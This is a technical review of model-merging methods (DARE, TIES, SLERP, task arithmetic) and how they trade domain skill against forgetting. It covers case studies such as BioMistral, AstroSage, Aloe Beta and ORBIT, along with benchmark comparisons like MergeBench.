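### BioMistral in other languages, and how truthful and well calibrated it is

Labrak and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate the ten tests into seven languages. The table gives the averages for six of them.

| Language | Mistral Instruct | BioMistral 7B | DARE | TIES | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 30.1 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| Chinese | 33.2 | 33.1 | 33.6 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
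| French | 36.3 | 37.1 | 37.5 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
| German | 37.6 | 38.7 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| Portuguese | 38.3 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 40.9 |
| Russian | 38.5 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 39.9 | 41.1 |

The team writes that the merges beat the original model on all tasks and in all languages, but in Arabic the DARE merge had a lower average score than either parent. SLERP outscored DARE in all six languages. The medical model scored between 54.5 and 62.9 in translation, without the collapse it had on PubMedQA. With no collapse to repair, DARE led the medical model by at most 0.7 points. Repeated runs varied by several points on individual tests, so leads this small are weak evidence.

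SLERP was also better calibrated than DARE, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was larger for DARE than for SLERP in all seven languages, and larger than the medical model's in six. Averaged over the languages, the gap was 17.1 points for DARE, 15.5 for SLERP, 15.2 for the medical model and 17.2 for Mistral Instruct. Random noise in the weights could plausibly make a model's confidence less reliable, but one merge is not enough evidence to establish that.

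Medical training had improved truthfulness, and merging with Mistral Instruct lost some of that gain. The test was the health-related part of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. With a prompt that asked for truthful answers, the medical model scored 61.4 and Mistral Instruct 48.5, giving a midpoint of 55.0. The DARE merge scored 54.0 and SLERP 55.1. With a plain prompt, DARE scored 49.6, the midpoint of the parents' 51.6 and 47.5. The question set is very small. The individual models' science scores are all multiples of one ninth, which implies nine science questions, and a single science answer moves the overall average by almost three points.

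The merge has had few general tests. One version of BioMistral's model card gives the merge's results on the six tests of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and BioMistral has matching scores for the unmerged model on two of them, both multiple-choice. The merge scored 58.3 against 54.3 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 79.9 against 79.1 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible way to continue a passage. It solved 15% of GSM8K, the only one of the six tests that needs written working. Without a score for Mistral Instruct under the same conditions, that result cannot show how much general ability the merge restored.

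### AstroSage 8B: a DARE-TIES merge with nothing dropped

de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy*, built AstroSage from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. They continued its pretraining on 3.3 billion tokens of astronomy text, made up of about 250,000 research preprints, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and some 800 textbooks. Supervised fine-tuning followed on another 2 billion tokens. Most of those were question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the preprints. A language model then graded 11 million pairs, and the team kept the 8.8 million with perfect marks.

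The resulting model had good astronomy knowledge but was weaker than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at multi-turn conversation and following style instructions. The researchers attributed this to Meta's far more extensive instruction tuning. They then used *mergekit* to merge the two models by DARE-TIES, with weights of 0.75 for AstroSage and 0.25 for the instruct model.

AstroSage 8B's builders set the merge to full density, so the software dropped and rescaled nothing. They do not say which model they used as the base. If it was the pretrained Llama, the merge has two deltas and comes close to a weighted average of the two siblings, except where the sign vote discards one of two conflicting changes. AstroSage 8B therefore provides evidence about merging, and possibly about sign votes, but not about random dropping, even though its recipe specifies a DARE method.

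The team's main test was AstroMLab-1, a set of 4,425 multiple-choice questions that largely the same researchers had generated from review articles not in AstroSage's training data. The merged model scored 80.9%, compared with 72.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 80.4% for GPT-4o, then among OpenAI's best models. Two astronomers each answered about a hundred questions, spending about 30 seconds on each question, and scored about 68%.

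The researchers report that merging raised the AstroMLab-1 score, but they do not give the unmerged model's score. To find out why the score rose, they fine-tuned the unmerged model, as a control, on multiple-choice questions unrelated to astronomy, using the benchmark's answer format. This model and the merged model scored almost the same when both had to answer in that format.

Unrelated questions cannot teach astronomy, so the unmerged model must already have contained the knowledge and lacked training in giving it in the required form. Merging in a quarter share of the instruct model's weights provided the same skill. The control also suggests that the merge lost little astronomy knowledge, since a model without that quarter share did no better. A short fine-tuning could therefore have replaced the merge on this test, and any advantage of merging would have to show up on broader tests.

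The team ran six benchmarks: IFEval for instruction-following, a harder version of MMLU, and tests of general reasoning, mathematics, graduate-level science, and decisions in complicated scenarios. Before the merge, AstroSage scored below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on five of the six. The merge recovered much of the shortfall, leaving a notable gap only on IFEval.

That gap seems to come from having less or poorer instruction data than Meta. It is not forgetting in the usual sense, since the pretrained Llama had no instruction tuning to forget. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had trained the same pretrained Llama, without any astronomy, on general instruction data that AstroSage's fine-tuning also used, and that model did even worse on IFEval. The merge gained some of the benefit of Meta's data through the weights.

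In a blind comparison on fifteen cosmology questions, three evaluators preferred the merged model's answers to those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 73% of cases. The evaluators did not see the unmerged model's answers, so their preference may be due as much to the astronomy training as to the merge.

### AstroSage 70B: the domain-pretrained model as base

For the larger version, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach in *AstroMLab 4* with the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, but mixed general web text into the continued pretraining to limit forgetting. The continued pretraining took about 168,000 GPU-hours and the supervised fine-tuning 43,000. The fine-tuning data included worked reasoning, so the model can write out its thinking before it answers.

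The DARE-TIES recipe for this merge drops some of the weight changes from both models. It combines the fine-tuned astronomy model, at 85% weight and density 0.9, with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, at 15% weight and density 0.5. The base model is the team's own model after continued pretraining and before fine-tuning.

The unusual base changes what each delta contains. Write C for the base, S for the fine-tuned astronomy model and I for the official instruct model. Leaving the sign vote aside, the merge is on average

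$$C + 0.85\,(S-C) + 0.15\,(I-C) = 0.85\,S + 0.15\,I$$

The base cancels in this average, but it determines what dropping can damage. The delta S − C holds only the fine-tuning, because the much longer continued pretraining is part of the base. Where the software drops an entry, the weight therefore returns to a value that already reflects training on the astronomy text. If the researchers had chosen the pretrained Llama as the base, a density of 0.9 would have removed the astronomy pretraining from a tenth of the weights. The choice resembles using Code Llama instead of Llama 2 as the base for WizardCoder, which made DARE work on that model.

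The two masks give each weight one of four outcomes:

| What the masks keep | Share of weights | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither entry | 5% | C |
| Only the fine-tuning entry | 45% | C plus 0.94 of (S − C) |
| Only the instruct entry | 5% | C plus 0.30 of (I − C) |
| Both entries | 45% | depends on the sign vote |

The second delta, I − C, contains Meta's instruction tuning but also the whole astronomy pretraining with its sign reversed, because Llama 3.1 70B Instruct never had that training. It is probably the larger of the two deltas. In software that takes the sign vote before applying the merge weights, it could determine the sign at many positions where the deltas conflict, despite its 15% share, and the merged model would lose the fine-tuning change there. Software that weights the deltas first would favour the astronomy model.

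The team tested the merged model on 3,846 questions from AstroMLab-1, after removing those that depended on details of a single paper. The model scored 89.0%, compared with 82.5% for Llama 3.1 70B, and matched the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in late 2025. The 8B version scored 81.9% on the same set, compared with 75.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains of 6.5 and 6.2 points are similar, although only one of the merges dropped entries.

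The paper gives no score for the model before merging, so none of the 6.5 points can be attributed to the merge. It also reports no general benchmarks, so it is unknown whether the 15% share of the instruct model had its intended effect. The researchers caution that general models probably keep an advantage in complex mathematics and problem-solving.

### Aloe Beta: merged first, then aligned

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's Aloe Beta is a family of four healthcare models. Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025), in *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, built them from the pretrained versions of Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). Without any continued pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on about two million examples, some 80% medical and 20% general. They included the general examples to prevent forgetting.

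Next, they merged each fine-tuned model with the official instruct model from the same pretrained ancestor, to add general instruction-following to the medical knowledge. The merges took little compute. Each ran on a single machine, and the two largest needed no GPU, whereas fine-tuning the largest model took more than 5,000 GPU-hours.

The team considered six merging methods and chose DARE-TIES based on its own benchmarks and earlier results, including BioMistral's. The BioMistral scores weakly support that choice, because SLERP did better there until the models were fine-tuned further.

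Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues give no merge weights or densities in their account of the merge. They also describe DARE-TIES as dropping the entries with the smallest magnitudes and rescaling the rest, whereas DARE drops entries at random. The difference could matter to anyone copying the recipe, because the magnitude-based rule did serious damage in Yu and colleagues' tests.

After the merge, the team aligned the models in two stages with direct preference optimisation. The first stage used about 252,000 preference examples on medicine, general helpfulness and safety, and the second used examples of attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The published scores are therefore for models that had been fine-tuned, merged and then aligned twice. The table gives their average accuracy on four sets of medical exam questions.

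| Starting model | Pretrained version | Official instruct model | Aloe Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.70 | 66.96 | 70.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.05 | 67.15 | 67.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.37 | 80.76 | 80.88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80.95 | 80.34 | 82.54 |

With Llama, Aloe Beta is within a point of the official instruct model at both sizes. The two 70B models have identical scores on two of the four exams, 79.73 on MedQA and 72.15 on MedMCQA, which is either a coincidence or an error in the table. With Qwen, the gains over the instruct model are larger, 3.4 and 2.2 points. But the pretrained Qwen models had already beaten their instruct versions on these exams, so the gains are more likely to come from the medical fine-tuning than from the instruct models.

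The merge was meant to bring general instruction-following, which the main evaluation does not measure. That evaluation covers medical exams, medical writing tasks, doctors' preferences and safety. Results on the writing tasks were mixed. In 695 blind choices by 49 medical evaluators, there were no statistically significant differences between the two larger Aloe models and their official instruct counterparts.

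On a benchmark of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the 70B Aloe model complied in 7% of cases, compared with 15% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The 72B model complied in 8%, compared with 14% for its Qwen counterpart. The 8B model did worse than its counterpart, at 22% compared with 17%. The models went through both the merge and safety training after fine-tuning, and the safety training is the more likely cause of the improvements.

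### How much weight these reports can bear

The astronomy gains are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions, which accounts for about one point either way on a test of 3,846 questions with a score near 89%. The difference between DARE and SLERP on PubMedQA could be due to chance. It was 1.9 points, and a score near 70% on that test's 500 questions is uncertain by about four points either way.

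Selection can also inflate the published figures. Labrak and colleagues report the gain from merging after fine-tuning for the best of their three merged models, which they picked using the same tests. Neither AstroSage paper explains how the team chose its merge weights. If the researchers tried several and kept the one that did best on AstroMLab-1, the final score is partly luck. The same applies to Aloe Beta if the benchmarks used to choose its merging method overlap with those in the published evaluation.

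The BioMistral and AstroSage papers also rely mainly on multiple-choice tests, and forgetting can have almost no effect on scores on these tests. The only detailed general results are for AstroSage 8B, where instruction-following was the ability that the merge did not fully restore.

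## Reports from builders who merged with the base without dropping weights

Four projects merged models without random dropping, so their results can be compared with those of the DARE merges. Three averaged weights, and the fourth trimmed the smallest weight changes. None reports a score for a DARE merge of the same models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of random dropping. The projects do show how well ordinary merging works and how much domain skill it loses.

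### Training hard, then merging back

Chen and colleagues ran the most thorough test while building the Thomson models for legal, tax and news work. They started from two instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 397 and 35 billion weights, and first changed how the models answer politically contested questions. They then continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens. About a third of the text was the company's own documents, a third was rewritten versions of those documents, and a third was general text meant to limit forgetting. This stage took about twelve days on 128 GPUs for the larger model. Finally, they interpolated between the resulting weights and the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from just before this stage.

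The team also tried gentler training, which preserved more general ability but reduced domain learning by about as much. After post-training (preference training and reinforcement learning), none of these models beat, on either domain or general tests, a model that had skipped continued pretraining.

To see how training and merging interact, Chen and colleagues varied three settings:

- the learning rate, at 2, 5, 10 and 20 millionths
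- the amount of text, at 20, 40, 100 and 200 billion tokens
- the merge weight λ on the trained checkpoint, from 0.1 to 1

The team gave every merged model the same amount of post-training before scoring it. The models at λ = 1 are a control, since they had the same post-training but no merge.

The team multiplied the learning rate by the number of tokens to get a single index of training strength, which varied a hundredfold. The index is crude because it gives the same value to a run on 200 billion tokens at the lowest rate and a run on 20 billion at the highest.

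Chen and colleagues found that strong training followed by a conservative merge, which keeps less of the trained weights, beat gentler alternatives on both domain and general tests. With strong enough training, the merged model also did better on both kinds of test than a model that had the same post-training but no continued pretraining. They had expected merging to limit the damage to general ability, and were surprised that it ended up higher.

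The long run merged at a low λ did better than the short run with no merge, though it may have ended no further from its starting weights, so distance from the start probably does not explain the result. Perhaps long training finds a better direction in which to move the weights, and the merge then limits how far they move.

In short pilot runs, the team looked for the learning rate that gave the lowest stable training loss. That rate also produced the best checkpoint after merging, so builders need not train more cautiously because they plan to merge.

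### What the finished Thomson models gained and lost

The sweep reports standardised scores, which rank the settings but do not show how many points of legal skill the model loses at a given λ. Scores in ordinary points are available for the finished models, after all the later training. The table covers the larger model and includes the checkpoint used in the merge, which was taken just before continued pretraining.

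| Test | Original Qwen | Before continued pretraining | Finished Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, average of ten categories | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Tax, average of two categories | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| General, average | 73.5 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| IFEval (instruction-following) | 91.4 | 92.4 | 89.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 88.1 | 87.0 | 87.8 |

Chen and colleagues identify coding as the one area of mild forgetting. Three of the four points lost there were lost before continued pretraining began. The merge could not have restored those three because the checkpoint it used also lacked them.

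The legal gain of 5.7 points is also a poor measure of what the merge preserved. About 70% of it comes from two of the ten categories, in which the model uses tools to carry out long research or legal tasks. Later training targeted those skills. The other eight categories gained about 2 points on average.

The general text in the training mix probably helped limit forgetting. In tests on smaller models, replacing publicly available general text with a more carefully chosen mix could raise code scores by 5.4 points and PubMedQA by 7.2. DatologyAI, the company that prepared the text, reports gains of 5% on legal tests and 2.5% on general ones from its work with Thomson Reuters, and credits them to the choice of data. Training on raw domain documents alone would likely cause more forgetting for the merge to repair.

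### German medical models: better exam scores, uneven behaviour

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, looked more closely at how merged models behave than the German medical study of eight Qwen models did. They continued pretraining three instruction-tuned models, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B, on about 20 billion tokens of German medical web text (two passes over roughly 10 billion), then merged each with its original by SLERP.

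They used the same merge recipe for all three, taken from a materials science study. In the first layer, the attention weights come entirely from the original model and the feed-forward weights entirely from the medical one. In the last layer this is reversed, and the layers in between use intermediate proportions. Averaged over the network, each parent contributes half. They tested no other setting.

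The table gives average scores on four German medical tests and five German general tests. It also gives a separate score for GSM8K, a set of word problems that is one of the five general tests.

| Model and test | Instruct original | After medical training | After merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, medical | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Mistral 7B, general | 47.7 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
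| Qwen2.5 7B, general | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, word problems | 58.2 | 63.4 | 66.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B, medical | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B, general | 70.8 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B, word problems | 65.0 | 53.8 | 56.9 |

The merge raised the medical average in all three models by 0.1 to 1.4 points, less than the standard error of about 1.6 on each average. All three improved on a set of 500 translated exam questions. Some other medical scores fell, with Mistral 7B losing 4.4 points (six questions) on anatomy and Qwen losing 2.3 on college medicine.

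The two smaller models showed no forgetting on these general tests, so the merge had nothing to repair. The tests are in German, and training on more German text probably helped. When Doll and colleagues trained Qwen on the same amount of unfiltered German web text, less than 1% of it medical, its medical average still rose by 2.6 points, nearly half the 5.8-point gain from medical text.

Only the 24B model showed forgetting. Its general average fell by 2.4 points, and the merge recovered 1.7 of them. On word problems it lost 11.2 points, and the merge recovered 3.1, just over a quarter. In the study of eight models, by contrast, the 4B Qwen3 recovered its whole loss on the same test.

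Doll and colleagues conclude that merging restored instruction-following, but they did not measure it directly. They had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of replies to German medical questions from the original and merged models. They left out the unmerged medical models, so the comparison shows which finished models give useful answers but not how much the merge contributed. The merged Qwen model beat its original in 66% of comparisons and lost 33%. Against the original Mistral Small 24B, the merged Qwen won 31% of comparisons, up from 9% for the original Qwen. The merged 24B model lost to its original.

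A second judge, GPT-4.1, checked 216 replies from each model for specific faults. Both small merged models made fewer unsupported claims and left out less, but were wordier. The merged Mistral 7B switched languages without being asked in 207 of the 216 replies, up from 12 for its original. Its average medical exam score had risen by almost seven points, so the exams did not reveal a fault that would make the model unusable for most patients and doctors. The merged Qwen model did not have this fault, and the number of its replies with spelling errors fell from 118 to 41.

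### An earlier case: securities filings

In *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (2024), Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues at Arcee AI, the maker of *mergekit*, continued pretraining Llama 3 70B Instruct on company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They planned to use 70 billion tokens of filings and 1 billion of general text, and evaluated a checkpoint trained on 20 billion tokens.

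The merge used TIES with a density of 0.75, which removed the smallest quarter of the weight changes and did not rescale the rest. If the changes follow a bell curve, that quarter accounts for only about 5% of their total size, so the merge is close to a plain interpolation. The merge weight was 0.25 in the first and last layers and 0.5 in the middle, except for attention in the last layer, where it was 0. The team writes that it also explored linear averaging, SLERP and DARE, but it compares only the original model, the filings model and the TIES merge.

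The recipe's text describes a merge with the instruct model, but the printed configuration names the pretrained Llama 3 70B as the base and lists only the filings model. Using this configuration would weaken the instruction tuning along with the filings training, because the filings model's delta against pretrained Llama contains both. The team's reported recovery suggests that the actual merge included the instruct model.

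Siriwardhana and colleagues show their results in charts and describe the directions of change. The general tests fell after continued pretraining, most of all on AGIEval, a collection of human exams, and on a group of commonsense and reading tests. The merge recovered much of the loss on every one. On domain tests the picture depends on what the test asks for:

| Domain test | After training on filings | After the merge |
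|---|---|---|
| Predicting the text of filings | better | slightly worse than before the merge, still better than the original |
| Classifying sentences as premises or claims | close to perfect | some loss, still well above the original |
| Questions about company accounts in conversation | better | better again |
| Questions about tables and text | little change | clearly better |
| Summarising financial text | no change | no change |

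The merge weakened the skills closest to the training text and strengthened those that require reading a question and working out an answer. The filings model also became better at predicting five kinds of general text, including code and mathematics, while its scores on general tests fell. It had kept its general language ability but become worse at using it to answer questions.

A model trained on the same kind of text does not always need a merge. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) reports little forgetting in small Llama 3 models after training on up to 400 million tokens of filings, a fiftieth of what the 70B model was trained on. Most of the improvement in predicting filings came within the first 300 million tokens. Models trained on modest amounts of text may therefore have lost little general ability for a merge to restore.

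### When a single merge comes too late

Each merge above took place once, after training on domain text had finished. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied a task for which that failed. They trained instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models to recommend products by reading codes for the items a customer has bought and predicting the code of the next one. These codes are much further from ordinary text than a medical article is, and the forgetting was correspondingly severe. The one-billion-weight model's average on eight text tests fell from 35.7 to 15.5, about what guessing would give, and nearly all of that loss came in the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps.

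Verma and colleagues then merged the finished model with the original by plain weighted averaging, at a range of merge weights λ. None of the merged models both recommended products well and handled text well.

Their method, ORBIT, merges during training instead. After each step it measures how far the weights have moved from the original, and whenever the distance passes a threshold it replaces the current weights with the midpoint between them and the original weights. Training then continues from there. If it averaged k times in a row, with no training in between, the weights would be

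$$\theta_k=\theta_{\text{original}}+\frac{1}{2^k}\left(\theta_{\text{current}}-\theta_{\text{original}}\right)$$

Each averaging with the base halves the changes that training has made to the weights so far. After three averagings, a change is an eighth of its original size unless further training renews it. The model therefore keeps the changes that are useful throughout training and gradually loses those that were useful only briefly.

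The distance measure is the share of weights whose sign has flipped, and the thresholds were 0.7% and 0.75%. Averaging became less frequent as training went on, until merges were about 3,000 steps apart. The table gives results for sports products. Recall is the percentage of cases in which the right product is among the model's top ten suggestions.

| Gemma 3, one billion weights | Text tests | Recall |
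|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.7 | 0 |
| Trained with no merging | 15.5 | 3.76 |
| Penalty for moving away from the original | 15.8 | 3.53 |
| Averaging every 2,000 steps | 30.3 | 2.15 |
| ORBIT, threshold 0.75% | 29.0 | 2.58 |

The penalty is the same kind that Deng and colleagues used in AdamR to keep a delta small, and at the reported strength it preserved almost nothing. Averaging on a fixed schedule worked, and ORBIT balanced the two skills somewhat better on all three product categories. On a four-billion-weight model the two methods were about level, with ORBIT scoring 47.9 on text and 2.58 on recall, and the fixed schedule scoring 48.1 and 2.54. The main benefit therefore came from averaging repeatedly, and the distance trigger added a smaller one.

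The comparison favours the averaged models in two ways. These models trained for up to 200,000 steps, four times as long as the unmerged model, although training that model for longer had not helped. The team also reports, for each run, the checkpoint that best balances the two skills.

### What recovery costs in domain skill

For the Gemma models, the table gives results at the ORBIT threshold with the best balance for each product category. It shows the share of ordinary training's recall gain that ORBIT kept and the share of the text loss that ORBIT avoided.

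| Model and products | Recommendation gain kept | Text loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, sports | 69% | 66% |
| 1B, toys | 67% | 76% |
| 1B, beauty | 64% | 74% |
| 4B, sports | 71% | 78% |

For each percentage point of the domain gain given up, the model kept two to three percentage points of the general ability it would otherwise have lost. This trade-off changes quickly with the strictness of the threshold. When Verma and colleagues measured straight-line distance instead of sign flips, a limit of 50 preserved all the text ability and left recall at 1.26, while a limit of 500 gave recall of 2.58 but lost the text ability entirely.

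Models trained on text from their field lost less domain skill when merged, and on some tests they improved. The merged 24B medical model gained a further 1.4 points on medical tests and recovered most of its loss on general ones. The merged filings model answered questions about company accounts better than its unmerged parent, and BioMistral's SLERP merge scored 55.4 on medical tests against 50.3 for the domain model. These tests require both knowledge of the field and the ability to answer in the expected way, so a merge can outscore both parents when each is stronger in one. Plain averaging can also beat the domain model on such tests, so a DARE merge that does so has not shown an advantage over averaging.

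Merging lowers scores on tests that depend almost entirely on the domain training, such as predicting filings, sorting sentences by type or naming the next product. A builder who scores a merge only on question-answering may therefore miss a loss of domain knowledge.

There is little evidence on the best merge weight. The medical and filings teams each report one recipe, with about half the weight or less on the domain model, without showing that it was the best. Verma and colleagues tried a range of weights for a single merge and found none that worked. Only Chen and colleagues varied both λ and the training, and their best values were towards the low end, with the strongest training. λ = 0.5 is therefore a reasonable first try for a lightly trained domain model, and a heavily trained one probably needs a lower value.

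## Benchmark comparisons of merging methods

Benchmark studies test DARE and plain averaging on the same models, which few builders' reports do. Most of these studies merge several specialised models into a common base, so the deltas interfere with one another and dropping can reduce that interference. A merge with only one delta has no interference, so the studies may overstate DARE's benefit for such merges.

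### Chat, mathematics and code in one model

Yu and colleagues ran the first comparison when they introduced DARE. They merged three fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, in pairs and all together, with the pretrained Llama 2 as the base. The three were the chat model WizardLM, the mathematics model WizardMath and a code model called llama-2-13b-code-alpaca. The table gives the results for task arithmetic with and without dropping.

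| Model | AlpacaEval (chat) | GSM8K (maths) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 67.20 | 2.20 | 36.59 | 34.00 |
| Maths model alone | – | 64.22 | – | – |
| Code model alone | – | – | 23.78 | 27.60 |
| Chat + maths, nothing dropped | 67.04 | 66.34 | 28.66 | 30.60 |
| Chat + maths, DARE | 67.45 | 66.26 | 26.83 | 32.40 |
| Chat + code, nothing dropped | 68.07 | – | 31.70 | 32.40 |
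| Chat + code, DARE | 67.83 | – | 35.98 | 33.00 |
| Maths + code, nothing dropped | – | 64.67 | 8.54 | 8.60 |
| Maths + code, DARE | – | 65.05 | 10.37 | 9.80 |
| All three, nothing dropped | 69.03 | 58.45 | 18.29 | 29.80 |
| All three, DARE | 69.28 | 56.48 | 23.17 | 31.60 |

The merged chat and maths model chatted about as well as the chat model and solved slightly more maths problems than the maths model. It was worse than the chat model at programming, in which neither parent had specialised. The chat model scored 36.59 on HumanEval, while the merged model scored 28.66 with plain task arithmetic and 26.83 with DARE.

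Yu and colleagues highlight three gains for DARE, each measured against one of the source models. On MBPP, the chat and code models merged with DARE scored 33.00, a 19.57% improvement over the code model's 27.60. Task arithmetic without DARE reached 32.40, so merging itself accounts for nearly all of that gain, and the chat model alone scored 34.00. Merging also accounts for nearly all of the gain in the other two examples, on GSM8K and AlpacaEval.

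The paper has 17 direct comparisons of task arithmetic with and without DARE, including those on the harder MATH test. DARE did better in 11 and worse in 6, with an average gain of 0.8 points. The whole net gain comes from the two code tests, and in the other nine comparisons DARE was 0.2 points behind on average. HumanEval has 164 problems, so one standard error at these scores is about 3.6 points, and DARE's largest gain, 4.9 points, is eight problems.

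DARE helped TIES more, raising GSM8K accuracy from 15.77 to 36.16 when TIES merged the chat and maths models. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the trimming step in TIES, which deletes small but useful changes unless DARE has already supplied zeros for it to remove. Even with DARE, the TIES merge was 30 points behind plain task arithmetic on mathematics. But its HumanEval score of 36.59 matched the chat model's, so the two methods weakened different abilities. One merge of all three models using TIES with DARE had the best chat score in the study, 72.50.

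In tests of the much smaller models BERT and RoBERTa on eight language tasks, adding DARE to five merging methods produced average changes of −0.03% to +0.84%.

Yu and colleagues also used DARE to merge two Mistral-based models into one that led the 7-billion-parameter class of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in late January 2024. The merged model averaged 75.49, compared with 75.29 for the better of its two parents. They did not report a merge of the same parents without dropping.

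### MergeBench: five specialists, one base

MergeBench (He et al.) is the most informative comparison of methods for merging several deltas, because it also measures what each merged model forgets. It uses eight base models. Four belong to Meta's Llama family (3.2 3B and 3.1 8B) and four to Google's Gemma 2 family (2B and 9B), because each size comes in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. It fine-tunes each one separately on instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, which gives 40 specialists. Each merge combines the five specialists that share a base.

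The study reports two percentages, a task score and retention. The task score is the ratio of the merged model's score to the relevant specialist's, averaged over the five skills. Retention is the average ratio of the merged model's score to the untouched base's on tests outside those skills: general knowledge, reading comprehension, medical and conversational question answering, and translation from French.

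He and colleagues give separate results for each base model. Averaging them by type of base shows a difference that the overall averages hide.

| Method | Task score, pretrained bases | Task score, instruction-tuned bases | Retention, pretrained bases | Retention, instruction-tuned bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the specialists | 73.5 | 92.8 | 88.4 | 93.6 |
| Task arithmetic, tuned λ | 79.8 | 94.6 | 80.8 | 95.7 |
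| DARE | 76.0 | 90.2 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| TIES | 74.6 | 95.1 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, data-free | 81.6 | 96.7 | 84.3 | 95.4 |

The last method keeps only the largest entries of each delta and averages the ones that overlap. A second version, which trains a mask to find the important entries, had the highest overall task score of the nine methods, 89.7 compared with 83.1 for DARE.

DARE had the lowest figure in the table on both measures when the base was instruction-tuned, which is the kind of base a builder repairing a domain model normally wants. On pretrained bases, DARE retained more than task arithmetic but learned less of the five skills. Lowering the merge weight has the same effect.

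Plain averaging is a special case of task arithmetic. Averaging five specialists is the same as setting λ = 0.2 for every delta, while a tuned λ is usually larger. For the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B, increasing λ raised the task score from 57.0 to 72.9 and lowered retention from 97.3 to 88.4. He and colleagues conclude that smaller merge weights forget less because they keep the model closer to its base.

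On six of the eight base models, either the plain average or task arithmetic beat DARE on both task score and retention. The exceptions were the two versions of Llama 3.2 3B. On the pretrained version, DARE scored 69.4 on the tasks and 94.3 on retention, a better trade-off than a straight line between the scores of the two plain merges would predict.

He and colleagues found that selective methods, which keep the largest or most important changes, protect the base model's knowledge well, and better than random dropping does. They suggest that randomness may explain DARE's lower task scores on larger models. Both findings are consistent with theory, which predicts that dropping adds noise.

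The retention tests measure whether a merged model has kept its knowledge and reading comprehension. They leave out instruction following, mathematics and code, the abilities that domain training most often damages. Some of the specialists were trained in these skills, so a merged model could gain them from a delta instead of recovering them from the base.

He and colleagues also trained a single model on all five skills together. It generally did better on those skills than the merged models but forgot more of its other abilities.

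### Merging whatever is publicly available

Public model collections contain many fine-tuned versions of the same base, made by different people for overlapping purposes. Hitit and colleagues tested whether merging a random selection of these versions produces a better general model. They took twelve fine-tuned versions of each of two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights, merged subsets of two to twelve, and scored the merged models on sixteen standard tests.

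The study compared task arithmetic, TIES, Model Stock, TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting. It did not include DARE, so its results don't show how DARE ranks. It is useful as a test of whether elaborate methods beat simple ones.

Task arithmetic was the only dependable method. It beat the base in 49% of merges of two models, 88% of merges of four, and every merge of six or more. The gains were small, averaging one point with all twelve models. A single fine-tuned model beat its base only a quarter of the time and scored 1.1 points lower on average. TIES usually scored slightly above the base. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which rebuild the deltas from their main directions, got worse as the number of models grew.

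Task arithmetic succeeded in large part because it changed the base model only slightly. Hitit and colleagues normalised the merge weights, so the software averaged the deltas, which largely cancelled because they pointed in nearly unrelated directions. If twelve such deltas have equal length, their average is only 29% as long as any one of them. Accuracy barely changed for λ between 0.1 and 1.9, and collapsed only at λ = 10. With normalising switched off, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose.

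TIES lost this protection because its sign vote prevents opposing changes from cancelling, and the team had to set its λ to 0.1 to keep it stable. Dropping would have a similar effect for a different reason, although the study did not test this. For unrelated deltas, DARE lengthens the average by a factor of 1/√(1 − p). At p = 0.9 this factor is 3.2, which brings the average of twelve deltas back to about 91% of a single delta's length.

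Models with clearly separate specialities were easier to merge. When the team merged three medical and three mathematical versions of Qwen3 8B, the merged model did about as well in each field as a merge of that field's three models alone.

Distance from the base does not fully explain forgetting. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights on one academic field after another and looked for measurements that track forgetting of earlier fields. The length of the weight change had a rank correlation of 0.48 with forgetting. A measure of how badly the new change fits the changes already in the model had a correlation of 0.59, which rose from 0.16 in the smallest model to 0.86 in the largest. Two weight changes of equal length can affect different inputs, and only one may disturb what the model already does.

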